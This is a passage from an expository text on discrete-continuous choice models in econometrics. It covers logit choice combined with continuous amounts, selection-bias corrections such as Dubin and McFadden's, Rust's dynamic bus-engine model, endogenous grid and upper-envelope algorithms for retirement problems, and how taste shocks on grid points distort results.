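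Koh also studied McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's in 55,158 urban census tracts, where each chain could have no outlets, one, or at least two. The data were compatible only with shocks that had a correlation of at least 0.96 between chains. Unobserved features that make a tract good for one chain evidently make it good for the others, so a model of these chains with independent shocks and no common shock would be badly wrong.

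## Adding a continuous amount chosen within each option

A household that installs electric heating also decides how much electricity to use, and a commuter who buys a car also decides how far to drive it. Economists call this a discrete-continuous choice, because the person picks one option from a list and an amount on a continuous scale. The simplest model has one preference shock for each option and none for the amount. Shocks to the amount require a different model.

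### Solving for the amount first

Suppose that using an amount x of option i gives utility

θ_i log x − p_i x + σε_i

Here p_i is the price per unit, and θ_i measures how much the person values using option i. Each dollar spent lowers utility by 1, so utility is in dollars. The person chooses both i and x, and the problem splits into two steps.

1. For each option, find the amount that maximizes θ_i log x − p_i x. The derivative, θ_i/x − p_i, is zero at x_i = θ_i/p_i.
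2. Substitute that amount to get the systematic utility v_i = θ_i log(θ_i/p_i) − θ_i, and apply the logit formula to the v_i.

The shock affects which option a person chooses but not how much of it they use, because it adds the same σε_i whatever the amount. Someone who strongly prefers option 1 and someone who barely prefers it both use θ_1/p_1. People who choose an option therefore use the same amount as people randomly assigned to it would.

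Economists call this v_i a conditional indirect utility, the highest utility a person can get given the option. Even the utilities in an ordinary logit can be interpreted this way. In *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice*, for example, the utility of an option is what a person gets by paying for it and spending the rest of their budget as well as possible.

If θ = (2, 1), p = (1, 0.5) and σ = 1, the chosen amount is 2 within each option. The systematic utilities are 2 log 2 − 2 = −0.61 for option 1 and log 2 − 1 = −0.31 for option 2, so the person chooses option 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.31)), or 42%.

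### Splitting the response to a price rise

Now raise the price of option 1 from 1 to 1.25.

| | p_1 = 1 | p_1 = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of option 1, if chosen | 2 | 1.6 |
| v_1 | −0.61 | −1.06 |
| v_2 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Probability of option 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Expected use of option 1 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Expected use is the probability times the amount, and it falls by 0.34. About 10 people in 100 switch to option 2 and stop using 2 units each, which accounts for 0.21. The 32 who stay with option 1 each use 0.4 units less, which accounts for the other 0.13. Counting the switchers at the new amount of 1.6 units would instead attribute 0.17 to each part. Such splits are therefore comparable across studies only if the studies use the same convention.

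Those who switch use 2 units of option 2, so total use across both options falls by only 0.13. If the options are a gasoline car and an electric car and the units are miles, the price rise reduces gasoline driving much more than it reduces total driving.

The switching response follows from the envelope theorem. Differentiating v_1 with respect to its price, and allowing the amount to adjust, gives

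dv_1/dp_1 = −x_1 + (θ_1/x_1 − p_1) · dx_1/dp_1 = −x_1

The bracket is zero because x_1 is already the best amount. A small price rise therefore lowers v_1 by the number of units the person was buying, times the rise. Combining this with the logit's own response gives

∂P_1/∂p_1 = −x_1 P_1(1 − P_1)/σ

which is −0.49 at the original price. For a rise of 0.25 it predicts a drop of 12 percentage points, while the true drop is 10. The formula overshoots because both x_1 and P_1(1 − P_1) shrink as the price rises.

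The amount has an own-price elasticity of −1 and the probability has one of −p_1 x_1(1 − P_1)/σ = −1.15, so expected use has an elasticity equal to their sum, −2.15. Hanemann, Labandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete-continuous models of residential energy demand*, stress that such a model has these three own-price elasticities, and it is easy to compare the wrong ones. The price of option 2 affects expected use of option 1 only through switching, since people who have chosen option 1 do not pay it.

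The log-sum measures what the price rise costs people. Its derivative with respect to p_1 is −P_1 x_1, the negative of expected use. The log-sum falls from 0.24 to 0.08, a loss of about 17 cents per person. Multiplying the price rise by the original expected use gives 21 cents, which is too high because it leaves out both kinds of adjustment.

### When the amount comes before the shocks

The two-step solution assumes that people know their shocks when they choose an amount. Suppose instead that a fishing crew buys fuel in the evening and chooses between two fishing grounds in the morning, after seeing the conditions at each. An amount x of fuel is worth θ_i log x at ground i, with θ = (2, 1) and σ = 1. Each unit of fuel costs 1.

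In the evening, the crew does not know which ground it will choose. Its expected utility from the best ground is the log-sum (up to a constant), so it maximizes the log-sum net of the cost of fuel, c(x):

σ log Σ_j exp(v_j(x)/σ) − c(x)

The derivative of the log-sum with respect to each v_j is P_j, so the first-order condition is

Σ_j P_j(x) v_j′(x) = c′(x)

The crew weights the marginal utility of fuel at each ground by the probability of going there. In the example, this gives (2P_1 + P_2)/x = 1. Since P_1 = x²/(x² + x) = x/(1 + x), the condition reduces to x² − x − 1 = 0, and the crew buys 1.62 units. It then chooses ground 1 with probability 62%.

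If the crew could buy fuel in the morning, it would buy 2 units for ground 1 or 1 unit for ground 2, and would choose ground 1 with probability 60%. Its expected utility would be 0.08 higher. An analyst who wrongly assumed morning purchases would see 1.62 units used at both grounds and conclude that θ is 1.62 at each, missing that fuel is worth twice as much at ground 1.

Planning ahead doesn't change the amounts chosen if the person can set a separate amount for each option and pays only for the option taken. Each first-order condition is then P_i(θ_i/x_i − p_i) = 0, and its solution is still x_i = θ_i/p_i.

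Suppose instead that the crew must pay in advance for both amounts, and that each ground needs its own gear, also at a price of 1 per unit. Then P_i θ_i/x_i = 1 for any gear the crew buys. More gear for one ground makes the crew more likely to go there, which raises the return on still more gear for it. The objective therefore has two peaks, one with 2 units of gear for ground 1 and none for ground 2, and a lower one with 1 unit for ground 2 and none for ground 1. A modeler should start the search for the maximum from several points.

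### One utility function for both decisions

An analyst could fit a logit to the options people choose and run a separate regression for the amounts, but the two equations may contradict each other. Suppose the logit uses v_i = a_i − bp_i, with utility in dollars. By the envelope theorem, people then use b units whatever the price, so a regression in which use falls as the price rises would be inconsistent with the logit.

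Deriving both decisions from one utility function prevents this. It also lets the amounts help to identify σ, which choices alone cannot do. In the worked example, spending on option 1 reveals that θ_1 = 2, so the price rise must lower v_1 by 2 log 1.25, or 0.45. If the share of option 1 had fallen from 42% to only 37%, the log-odds would have changed by half that much, and σ would be about 2. (Matching the original share would then require adding a constant to one of the utilities.)

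When a dollar's effect on utility is not always 1, the amount comes from Roy's identity:

x_i = −(∂v_i/∂p_i)/(∂v_i/∂y)

where y is income. The numerator is the utility lost per unit of price, and the denominator converts it to dollars. *Empirical Welfare Analysis with Hedonic Budget Constraints* (2024) extends the result to prices that vary with the amount. If a power company changes its tariff slightly, the loss to a household in dollars is the increase in the bill for the amount it already uses, even if the rate per unit rises with use.

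Two papers from 1984 brought this approach into wide use. Hanemann (1984), in *Discrete/continuous models of consumer demand*, wanted to explain which recreation sites people visit and how often. The options in this model are perfect substitutes apart from quality. A unit of option j provides ψ_j units of service, with

log ψ_j = λ_j + σε_j

where λ_j depends on the option's measured attributes. The person buys the option with the lowest price per unit of service, p_j/ψ_j. That is the option with the highest λ_j − log p_j + σε_j, so the choice is a logit with v_j = λ_j − log p_j.

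The shock is now part of quality, so it can change the amount as well as the choice. If demand for the service has a constant price elasticity of −e, the amount is proportional to p_j^(−e) · ψ_j^(e−1). With e = 1, the amount doesn't depend on quality, so the shock affects only the choice, as in the worked example. With e = 0.5, people with a high shock buy fewer units because each unit gives them more of the service. People who choose an option tend to have high shocks for it, and on average they use P_j^((1−e)σ) times as much as people assigned to it at random. With e = 0.5, σ = 1 and a 42% share, they use 65% as much.

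*Examining demand elasticities in Hanemann's framework* notes that researchers who apply the model to shopping have often found quantity elasticities of about −1, regardless of brand or product. An analyst who finds this should check whether the formula allows any other value. In the worked example, the amount θ_i/p_i has an elasticity of exactly −1 for every possible θ_i, so the estimate would be −1 whatever the data.

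### Electric heating and selection bias

The other paper, McFadden and Dubin's *An Econometric Analysis of Residential Electric Appliance Holdings and Consumption* (1984), studied home energy use. They took data from a 1975 survey of 3,249 American households, keeping only homes where a single fuel, electricity or gas, heated both the rooms and the water. They specified a conditional indirect utility for each fuel, used these utilities in a logit for the choice of heating, and applied Roy's identity to get a linear equation for electricity use.

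Earlier studies had regressed electricity use on prices, income and indicators for the appliances a household owned. This gives biased results if unrecorded tastes affect both which appliances a household buys and how much electricity it uses. A household that likes a very warm house uses more energy than its income and house size predict, and the same preference may influence which heating system it buys. The households that own a given system are then an unrepresentative sample of those that could have bought it.

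The worked example shows how large the bias can be. Keep its choice probabilities, but suppose use of option 1 is 2/p_1 + 0.5(ε_1 − 0.577), so that people with a stronger taste for the option also use more of it. The average of ε_1 − 0.577 among those who choose option 1 is −log P_1. This is 0.86 at the original price and 1.14 after the price rise, because only the keener users stay. Their average use therefore falls from 2.43 to 2.17, or by 11%. But the price rise reduces any given person's use by 0.4, which is 20% of the average amount without selection, so an analyst who compared users before and after would miss nearly half the percentage effect.

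To correct the bias, McFadden and Dubin assumed that the unexplained part of demand, η, depends linearly on the shocks:

E[η | ε_1, …, ε_J] = Σ_j r_j(ε_j − 0.577)

Each r_j measures how strongly a taste for option j goes with higher use. What remains is to average the shocks over the people who chose option i. The average of ε_i − 0.577 is −log P_i, as before. For another option j, let m_j be the average of ε_j − 0.577 among people who did not choose it. It is the same whichever rival they chose, because the utility of the best rival does not depend on which rival it is. The average over everyone is zero, so

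P_j(−log P_j) + (1 − P_j)m_j = 0

and m_j = P_j log P_j/(1 − P_j). For people who choose option 1 at the original price, the two averages are 0.86 for ε_1 and −0.75 for ε_2. Estimation then takes three steps.

1. Fit the logit to the choices and compute each household's probabilities.
2. For households that chose option i, compute −log P_i and, for every other option j, P_j log P_j/(1 − P_j).
3. Regress the amount on price, income and other measured variables, with these terms included. Their coefficients estimate the r_j.

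The ordinary standard errors from the third step are wrong because they treat the estimated probabilities as known. Hanemann avoids this by fitting both decisions at once. Each household's contribution to the likelihood is the probability of its choice times the density of its amount given that choice. This uses the data more efficiently, but a misspecified demand equation can distort the estimates of the choice model too.

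Hanemann and colleagues report that the corrected coefficients in the electricity study differed markedly from the ordinary least squares estimates, which supports the suspicion that the same tastes affect both decisions. McFadden and Dubin also showed how to use the whole sample in one regression, either by using the predicted choice probabilities as instruments for the appliance indicators or by replacing the indicators with them.

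### How well the correction works

The original method assumes that the r_j add up to zero, but in the example just given they are 0.5 and 0. *Selection bias corrections based on the multinomial logit model* (Bourguignon, Gurgand and Fournier, 2007) found in simulations that dropping this assumption gives more robust estimates. In many cases, the correction also did better than the more common method of Lee (1983), which summarizes all the shocks in a single term. Dahl's (2002) alternative, which lets the correction be a flexible function of the choice probabilities, also did well. The corrections worked fairly well even when the choices violated IIA.

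That is reassuring for an analyst who cares only about the amounts, but it does not correct the predicted switching between options. For cases where similar options make the plain logit implausible, *Consumer Durable Choice and the Demand for Electricity* derives the averages needed for the generalized extreme value family, which includes the nested logit.

The regression works best when some variable affects the choice but not the amount. The cost of installing a heating system is a good candidate, since it should not affect how much a household uses the system, apart from a small effect on income. Without such a variable, the correction terms depend on the same prices and incomes as demand, and the regression can distinguish their effects from those of prices and incomes only because the correction terms are nonlinear.

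*Identification and Estimation of Semiparametric Multilayered Sample Selection Models* (2026) shows that this curvature can be enough. It assumes that shocks are Gumbel and that the unexplained part of an outcome depends, possibly nonlinearly, only on the person's shock for the option they chose. In its example, an unrecorded liking for technical occupations may reflect skills that also raise pay in those jobs. A single continuous variable can then identify its own effect on pay, even if it also affects the choice of occupation. But the result depends on the exact shape of the Gumbel distribution, and choice data usually give little evidence about that shape, so a variable such as installation cost is still worth looking for.

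Because of selection, an analyst also cannot directly infer from the data how much of a rejected option people would have used had they chosen it. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) addresses this problem when people repeatedly choose both an option and an amount.

### Mismatches between the model and the data

The electricity study was meant to derive both decisions from one utility function, but Michael Hanemann and colleagues argue that it did not fully succeed. Hanemann developed the rival model, but the criticisms are easy to check. The study included the price of gas in the utility of heating with electricity. None of the other appliances in the data ran on gas, so the gas price should not matter to a household that has chosen electric heating.

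The second problem is that the choice concerned heating, while the survey recorded total electricity use. McFadden and Dubin treated the electricity for air conditioners, freezers, televisions and other appliances as a fixed quantity calculated from engineering data. Preferences then determine how much electricity heats a house but not how much cools it, which is odd. Hanemann and colleagues show that this treatment fits utility maximization only if electricity for television is a perfect substitute for electricity for heating. They recommend starting from a utility function that covers every use. Roy's identity then gives total electricity use, the quantity the survey measured, for each heating system.

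Later studies often dropped the common utility function instead. Bernard and colleagues (1996) had only total electricity use, while Liao and Chang (2002) had fuel use for each purpose, but both fitted a linear utility for the choice and separate demand equations. This is a reasonable way to predict use, but an analyst can no longer use the fitted equations to calculate what a price rise costs households.

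Some households heat with gas and also burn wood or run an electric heater. A logit over single fuels does not allow for this, and redefining the options as combinations of fuels leaves several amounts to explain. Wales and Woodland (1983) developed models that let a person use several options at once and none of the rest, and Bhat (2008) made such models practical for long lists of options.

The same modeling choice arises with cars. *Which Green Technology to Subsidize?* (2026) estimates demand for cars in South Korea, including hybrid and battery electric models. The utility of a car depends on its price after subsidies, cost per kilometer, acceleration, size and other attributes, plus an extreme value shock. Sensitivity to price is inversely proportional to income. The model treats mileage as a fixed characteristic of the consumer, like income, so people in it do not drive more when they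 buy a car that is cheaper to run. It also assumes that mileage is independent of the shocks, which rules out the kind of selection that McFadden and Dubin found.

How much this simplification matters depends on what we want to predict. If the cost per kilometer of option 1 in the worked example falls from 1.25 to 1, a model that fixes the distance at 1.6 predicts that the option's share rises from 32% to 41%, close to the 42% when people choose the distance. But it predicts that expected driving with option 1 rises by only 0.15, compared with 0.34 when people choose the distance. Fixed mileage may be accurate enough for predicting which cars people will buy under a subsidy, but forecasting those cars' electricity demand requires a model in which drivers choose how far they go.

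## Solving problems in which both choices repeat over time

The household in the previous section chose its heating once. Many choices repeat, and each one affects what the person can do later. Someone who retires this year gives up next year's salary, and money spent this year can't be spent next year. The person must therefore weigh current utility against the expected value of everything that follows.

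### Logit choices with a future

Start with a discrete choice alone. Let x be the state, which is whatever both the agent and the analyst observe that matters for the future, such as the mileage on an engine. Option i gives utility u_i(x) + σε_i now and leads to a new state x′. If β is the weight on next period's utility, the highest expected utility V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x, ε) = max_i { u_i(x) + σε_i + βE[V(x′, ε′) | x, ε, i] }

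This is hard to solve as it stands, because V depends on a whole list of continuous shocks as well as on x. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, removed the shocks from the calculation with an assumption called conditional independence:

p(x′, ε′ | x, ε, i) = q(ε′ | x′) · p(x′ | x, i)

It makes two claims. The next state depends on the current state and choice, but not on the current shocks. And the past affects next period's shocks only through next period's state. The expected future value then doesn't depend on ε. If the shocks are also independent Gumbel draws, the expected utility of next period's best option is the log-sum derived earlier, so each option has a value

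v_i(x) = u_i(x) + βE[σ log Σ_j exp(v_j(x′)/σ) | x, i]

and the choice probabilities are the logit formula with these v_i(x) as the systematic utilities. (The formula leaves out 0.577σ per future period, which is harmless as long as every option leads to the same number of future shocks.) With a last period, one computes the values backwards from it. Without one, one can start from any guess and apply the formula repeatedly, since each pass shrinks the error by at least the factor β. If the choice has no effect on the next state, the future terms cancel and McFadden's static logit is left.

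Suppose an old engine costs 2 more per month to run than a new one, a replacement costs 3, two months remain, and σ = β = 1. A new engine stays new. In the last month, keeping an old engine is worth −2 and replacing it is worth −3, so the owner replaces it 27% of the time. The log-sum for that month is −1.69 with an old engine and 0.05 with a new one. In the first month, keeping an old engine is worth −2 − 1.69 = −3.69 and replacing it is worth −3 + 0.05 = −2.95, so the owner replaces it 68% of the time. A static logit would give 27% in both months.

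Rust studied the replacement of bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin, where Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance. Without shocks, the theory implies that Zurcher should replace every engine at the same mileage, but the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust argues that it is inconsistent to solve the model without shocks and add an error to its predictions afterwards, because this assumes both that Zurcher optimizes and that he departs from the optimum at random. In Rust's model, the shocks are factors that Zurcher observes and the analyst doesn't, and Zurcher allows for future shocks when he decides whether to replace an engine.

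Rust estimated the model with two nested loops. The inner loop solves for the values at given parameters, and the outer loop searches for the parameters that make the observed replacements most probable. One evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

### What conditional independence excludes

Rust admits that the assumption is strong. It rules out any shock that also changes the next state. If an odd noise makes Zurcher keep a bus off the road for a few weeks, the noise affects next month's mileage directly, and the second factor in the assumption is wrong.

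More seriously, conditional independence excludes unobserved differences that last, like the earlier commuter's dislike of buses. Suppose half of all engines are robust, with a 1% chance of replacement each month, and half are frail, with a 5% chance, and that only Zurcher can tell which is which. After 60 months without a replacement, 92% of the surviving engines are robust. The average replacement rate has fallen from 3% to 1.3% a month, although no single engine's rate has changed. An analyst who assumes conditional independence would conclude that old engines are cheap to keep running. Rust reduced the problem by letting the parameters differ between groups of similar buses, but differences within a group remain.

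### How retirement puts kinks in the value of wealth

*The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models* (Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) adds a continuous choice. A worker with wealth M decides each period how much to consume, c, and whether to retire permanently. Utility is log c, minus δ if the person works. Savings M − c, which cannot be negative, earn a gross return R, and a person who works receives income y at the end of the period.

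Leave out the shocks for now, and let T be the last period of life. The two-step method of the previous section still applies within a period: find the best consumption for each option, then compare the two values,

v_t(M, retire) = max_c { log c + βW_{t+1}(R(M − c)) }

v_t(M, work) = max_c { log c − δ + βV_{t+1}(R(M − c) + y) }

where W is the value of being retired and V, the value of being a worker, is the larger of the two option values. The trouble comes from this maximum. By the envelope theorem, an extra unit of wealth is worth 1/c. Someone who retires has less to live on and consumes less, so the value of retiring rises more steeply with wealth than the value of working. Where the two curves cross, the slope of V jumps upward.

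Iskhakov and colleagues illustrate their method with R = 1, β = 0.98, δ = 1 and y = 20. Everyone retires in period T, because income would come too late to spend. In period T − 1, a worker retires if wealth is at least 30.4. At that threshold, consumption falls from 25.5 to 15.4 and the slope of V rises from 0.039 to 0.065. Iskhakov and colleagues call this change in slope a primary kink.

Now go back to period T − 2 and consider a worker who will stay in work this period. The first-order condition, which economists call the Euler equation, is 1/c = βR/c′, where c′ is next period's consumption. It has one solution if the person plans to work next period and another if the person plans to retire then:

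c = (M + 40)/2.94 or c = (M + 20)/2.94

For any wealth M between about 26.1 and 36.4, there are two local optima: consuming more and continuing to work, or consuming less and retiring next period. They are equally good at M = 30.56, where the person can consume 24.0 and keep working or consume 17.2 and retire next period. Saving exactly enough to reach the kink is never optimal, because saving slightly more or slightly less is always better. As wealth rises past 30.56, consumption therefore jumps down and the slope of the value function jumps up. This secondary kink causes another one a period earlier, and so on back to the start of life.

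Each earlier period thus has its own threshold as well as the effects of all later ones. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that in period t the consumption function has T − t downward jumps if βR is at most 1 and δ is not too large. Each jump occurs at a level of wealth where the planned retirement date changes. Dobrescu and Shanker (2024), in *A fast upper envelope scan method for discrete-continuous dynamic programming*, describe the value function as the upper edge of many concave curves, one for each sequence of future choices. If people could return to work, the number of possible sequences would double with every period.

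The jumps are differences in consumption between people with slightly different wealth who follow different plans. They do not make any one person's consumption erratic. With βR = 1, theory predicts constant consumption in a model without retirement, and the workers simulated by Iskhakov and colleagues also consume the same amount in every period of their lives.

### An algorithm that starts from savings

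One way to solve such a model is to search for the best consumption at each point on a grid of wealth levels, but the search is slow and interpolating between the points blurs the kinks. In 2006 Christopher Carroll proposed the endogenous grid method, which starts from a grid of savings levels instead, because the Euler equation then gives consumption directly. Iskhakov and colleagues extended the method to problems with a discrete choice.

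With shocks, a worker doesn't know which option will be best next period. The expected value of next period's wealth is a log-sum, and its derivative weights the slope for each option by the probability of choosing it, as it did for the fishing crew that bought fuel the evening before. The Euler equation becomes

1/c = βR · E[P(work | M′)/c′(M′, work) + P(retire | M′)/c′(M′, retire)]

where M′ is next period's wealth and E averages over any uncertainty about income. The algorithm runs as follows.

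1. In the last period, set consumption equal to wealth for both options.
2. Go back one period and choose a rising grid of savings, A_1 = 0, A_2, A_3 and so on.
3. For each A_j, compute next period's wealth, RA_j + y for someone who works now. Look up next period's consumption and logit probabilities at that wealth.
4. Put them into the right side of the Euler equation and take the reciprocal. This is current consumption, c_j.
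5. Add savings back to get M_j = A_j + c_j, the current wealth at which saving A_j satisfies the Euler equation.
6. Check that M_j rises along the grid. For a given discrete choice, a richer person never saves less, so a fall in M_j means that some of the points are not optimal.
7. If M_j falls, split the points into stretches, compare their values at each level of wealth, and delete the points that lie below another stretch. Adding the crossing point makes the result more accurate.
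8. For wealth below M_1, set consumption equal to wealth, because the person would like to borrow but can't.
9. Do the same for the option of retiring, which needs no weighting because a retiree has no later discrete choice. Compute the logit probabilities and return to step 2.

None of the steps requires searching for the root of an equation. Without shocks, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the program must also locate each period's retirement threshold. The next table shows some of the points around the fall in M when the steps are applied to the worker in period T − 2, without shocks and with savings of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

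| Savings A | Next wealth | Next consumption | Current consumption | Current wealth M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 29.7 | Kept |
| 7 | 27 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 31.2 | Deleted |
| 10 | 30 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 35.8 | Deleted |
| 11 | 31 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 27.0 | Deleted |
| 13 | 33 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 30.0 | Deleted |
| 14 | 34 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 31.5 | Kept |

As savings rise from 10 to 11, next period's wealth passes the retirement threshold and M drops from 35.8 to 27.0. The two stretches cross at M = 30.56, so the program deletes the points with savings from 7 to 13. Iskhakov and colleagues solved the whole problem, with 2,000 grid points and 20 periods, in 0.17 seconds on a laptop. This was about 20 times faster than a simple search over 500 wealth levels, which also missed many of the jumps.

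### What the shocks smooth and what they leave

Shocks replace the maximum of the two values with a log-sum, which has no kink. Near the old threshold, the slope of the value function now rises gradually from the slope for working to the slope for retiring. That removes every primary kink, for any σ above zero. But a slope that rises gradually still rises, so the value function need not be concave. Differentiating the log-sum twice gives

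Σ_i P_i v_i″ + (1/σ) Σ_i P_i (v_i′ − m)², where m = Σ_i P_i v_i′

The first term is negative if each option's value is concave, while the second is positive and grows as σ shrinks. In the example with σ = 0.05, the terms are −0.0015 and 0.0033 at the threshold in period T − 1, so the value function still curves upward there.

However, consumption in period T − 2 no longer jumps. The worker maximizes log c plus β times the future value, and log c adds a curvature of −1/c², here −0.0026. This outweighs the 0.98 × 0.0019 from the future value, so the Euler equation has only one solution. Repeating the calculation across all wealth levels shows that the jump in this example disappears once σ exceeds about 0.045. With a smaller σ, the program still has to check for falls in M and delete points.

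Jumps in consumption that involve earlier retirement need less smoothing. In period T − 4, consumption falls only from 22.2 to 18.0 at the retirement threshold, because the person spreads the lost income over more periods. This fits what Iskhakov and colleagues found for period T − 5, when the consumption of a worker who keeps working jumps at four levels of wealth. Setting σ = 0.01 clearly removes only the jump at the highest wealth, while σ = 0.05 removes all four.

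Uncertain income also helps remove the jumps, since a worker who can't predict next year's wealth can't plan to land just to one side of a kink. When the logarithm of income has a variance of 0.005, σ = 0.01 is enough to remove them. Uncertain income cannot replace the preference shocks, because the worker still knows their current wealth when choosing between working and retiring, so the primary kinks remain.

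Income uncertainty can even create a numerical problem. A program usually represents uncertain income by a few values, such as ten. Without taste shocks, next period's wealth crosses the retirement threshold at a different level of current wealth for each value, and consumption makes a small false jump at each of those levels. Taste shocks with σ = 0.05 also remove these jumps.

### A bound on the smoothing error

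A modeler who adds shocks only to make the computation easier needs to know how far they move the answer. In a single period with J options, the log-sum is at least the highest option value and exceeds it by at most σ log J.

Over several periods the errors add up. If next period's value is too high by at most e, then today's is too high by at most σ log 2 + βe. Starting from the last period and working back, Iskhakov and colleagues get

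0 ≤ (value with shocks) − (value without) ≤ σ log 2 · (1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−t))

at every level of wealth. Here the shocks must have a mean of zero, so one has to subtract 0.577σ from each standard draw. The constant matters here because only workers receive shocks, and without the correction each extra period as a worker would bring a bonus of 0.577σ.

For σ = 0.05 with five periods left, the bound is 0.20. Multiplying consumption by k in every remaining period adds log k times the same sum of discount factors, so the bound is equivalent to k = 2^σ. The error is therefore equivalent to raising consumption in every remaining period by at most 3.5% when σ = 0.05 and 0.7% when σ = 0.01, however many periods remain. It is usually much smaller, because only a person who is indifferent between the options in every period would reach the bound. A period in which one option is better by 10σ adds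 almost nothing to the error.

The bound limits errors in values but not in decisions. In period T − 2 of the example, a worker with wealth of 30.0 who stays in work should consume 23.8. With σ = 0.05, the program gives 19.6, a compromise between planning to work and planning to retire. At any given wealth, the error in consumption vanishes as σ shrinks, unless the person is exactly indifferent between two plans. Near a jump in consumption, however, σ has to be very small before the error becomes small. A smoothed model is therefore safer for computing welfare, or averages over many people, than for predicting what someone near a threshold will do.

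The shocks also bias choices slightly toward work, even with a mean of zero, because a worker can choose after seeing next period's shocks and a retiree cannot.

### Simulated estimates

Iskhakov and colleagues tested how smoothing affects estimation. They simulated 50,000 people for 44 periods, with income of 1 and relative risk aversion of 2, and estimated δ, the disutility of work, from their choices. The true δ was 0.1 or 0.5. They repeated this 200 times for each setting. Given wealth and the discrete choice, the model predicts consumption exactly, so they added measurement error to the consumption data. (Other models put shocks on every level of savings instead.)

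When the simulated people had shocks, with σ of 0.01 or 0.05, a grid of only 50 points gave estimates of δ with a typical error of about 0.001. Adding grid points reduced the error further, and raising the variance of income from 0.001 to 0.05 cut it by a factor of about ten.

The harder case is when people have no shocks but the analyst adds them anyway. For a given number of grid points, the error first fell as σ rose and then increased. A little smoothing helps because a coarse grid approximates a smooth function better than one with jumps. Too large a σ biases the estimates because the program then solves a noticeably different problem. With 50 grid points and σ = 0.01, the estimates were about as accurate as with 500 points and almost no smoothing. The best σ was lower when income was uncertain, because uncertain income already partly smooths the function.

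This test was easy in that the analyst knew every parameter except δ. In real data, an error in the imposed σ could distort several estimates at once. The figure of 0.01 also does not carry over to other models, because σ is in units of utility. A modeler can instead use the halving check mentioned earlier while doubling the number of grid points. In applied work that treats the shocks as real tastes, the estimated σ is usually much larger than 0.05, and Iskhakov and colleagues expect few numerical problems.

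### Later ways to remove the wrong points

Step 6 relies on richer people never saving less, which is not true in every model. Giulio Fella's 2014 method, which searches directly for the best choice wherever the value function is not concave, needs a similar condition. Dobrescu and Shanker drop this condition. Their fast upper envelope scan sorts all the points by wealth and moves through them from left to right. Along any one plan for future discrete choices, savings change smoothly and the value curve gets flatter. A sudden change in savings can be optimal only where another plan becomes better than the current one, and there the value curve gets steeper. The scan therefore deletes a point if savings jump and the value curve gets flatter.

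In the earlier table, the sorted points near the crossing have wealth of 29.7, 30.0, 31.2 and 31.5 and savings of 6, 13, 7 and 14. From the first point to the second, savings jump by 7 and the slope of the value drops from about 0.04 to 0.01, so the scan deletes the second. The third continues the first point's plan without a jump, so the scan keeps it for now. At the fourth, savings jump again but the slope rises to 0.09, so the fourth stays too. But the third point is wrong, because it continues the old plan just past the crossing at 30.56. The scan therefore looks back for an earlier point on the new plan, here the one at 30.0, and deletes the third point because it lies below the line joining that earlier point to the fourth.

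The user has to choose how large a change in savings counts as a jump. *How FUES Works*, a guide to the scan, recommends setting this threshold to the steepest slope that a single plan allows, which is 1 in a simple consumption problem.

In the retirement model, the scan and the method of Iskhakov and colleagues gave the same solution for every set of parameters that Dobrescu and Shanker tried. The scan has an advantage in a model of housing with a cost of moving. There, a household with slightly more wealth can buy less housing today because it becomes worthwhile to save for a later move. The check for falling wealth would treat these correct points as errors. A pass through the housing model took about 7 seconds with the scan and 260 seconds with a direct search.

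Dobrescu and Shanker prove that the scan finds exactly the right points if the grid is fine enough and the jumps between plans do not become arbitrarily small. Taste shocks can violate the second condition, because they create a continuum of possible future plans. The scan still worked in their examples with shocks, but the proof may not cover the models in which a logit modeler would use the scan.

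In *A Simple Upper-Envelope Method for Non-Concave EGM*, Bueren avoids both the sorting and the jump threshold. Where M falls, Bueren draws a straight line through the point on each side, with a slope equal to the marginal utility of consumption at that point, and deletes the points between the two stretches up to where the lines cross. For the fall from 35.8 to 27.0 in the table, the lines cross at 30.53, close to the true value of 30.56. This method still treats every fall in M as an error, so it would not suit the housing model.

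Bueren timed all three methods on the retirement model without shocks, using 250 to 2,000 grid points. Compared with the 2017 routine, the scan was 2.4 to 5.7 times faster and the straight-line method was 2.7 to 7.0 times faster, with similar accuracy. The added speed matters mostly in estimation, which may require solving the model thousands of times. For models with taste shocks and a last period, the Python package dcegm combines the algorithm of Iskhakov and colleagues with an extended version of the scan, though its developers still label it a pre-release.

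## Putting shocks on the levels of a continuous choice

In the retirement model, the shocks affect only whether a person works. Wealth and that decision then determine consumption exactly. Some models also need randomness in the amount consumed or saved. Modelers usually add it by replacing the range of amounts with a grid and giving each grid point its own Gumbel shock. A household deciding how much to save then faces an ordinary logit with perhaps 200 options. This is easy to program, but the results can depend on the number of grid points.

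### The number of grid points changes the answer

Suppose a person can stay out of a market, which is worth 0, or enter it at one of n levels of activity, each also worth 0. All n + 1 options have independent shocks with σ = 1. Each option is equally likely to be chosen, so the person enters with probability n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 with one level, 10/11 with ten and 100/101 with a hundred.

The log-sum of entering is σ log n, so doubling the number of levels adds σ log 2. The same formula applied to the shopper choosing among districts, where n was the number of real shops. Here n is the number of grid points, so a programmer who doubles the grid to get a more accurate solution unintentionally makes entering more attractive.

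In a model with many periods, the person collects this bonus every period. With 200 equally good levels, σ = 0.01 and logarithmic utility, the bonus is equivalent to 5.4% more consumption in every period. Gordon (2019) points out in *Efficient Computation with Taste Shocks* that the expected value goes to infinity as the number of choices grows.

### Three corrections

The simplest correction is to subtract σ log n from the utility of each level. Gordon and Guerron-Quintana (2018), in *A Quantitative Theory of Hard and Soft Sovereign Defaults*, do this by shifting the mean of the shocks. The log-sum becomes

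σ log [(1/n) Σ_j exp(v_j/σ)]

which equals v when every level is worth v, however many there are. But this correction penalizes useless levels. If a programmer extends a grid of ten good levels by ten that nobody would choose, the value of entering falls by σ log 2 and its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

A second correction gives each grid point a weight m_i, such as the width of the interval it represents:

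P_i = m_i exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j m_j exp(v_j/σ)

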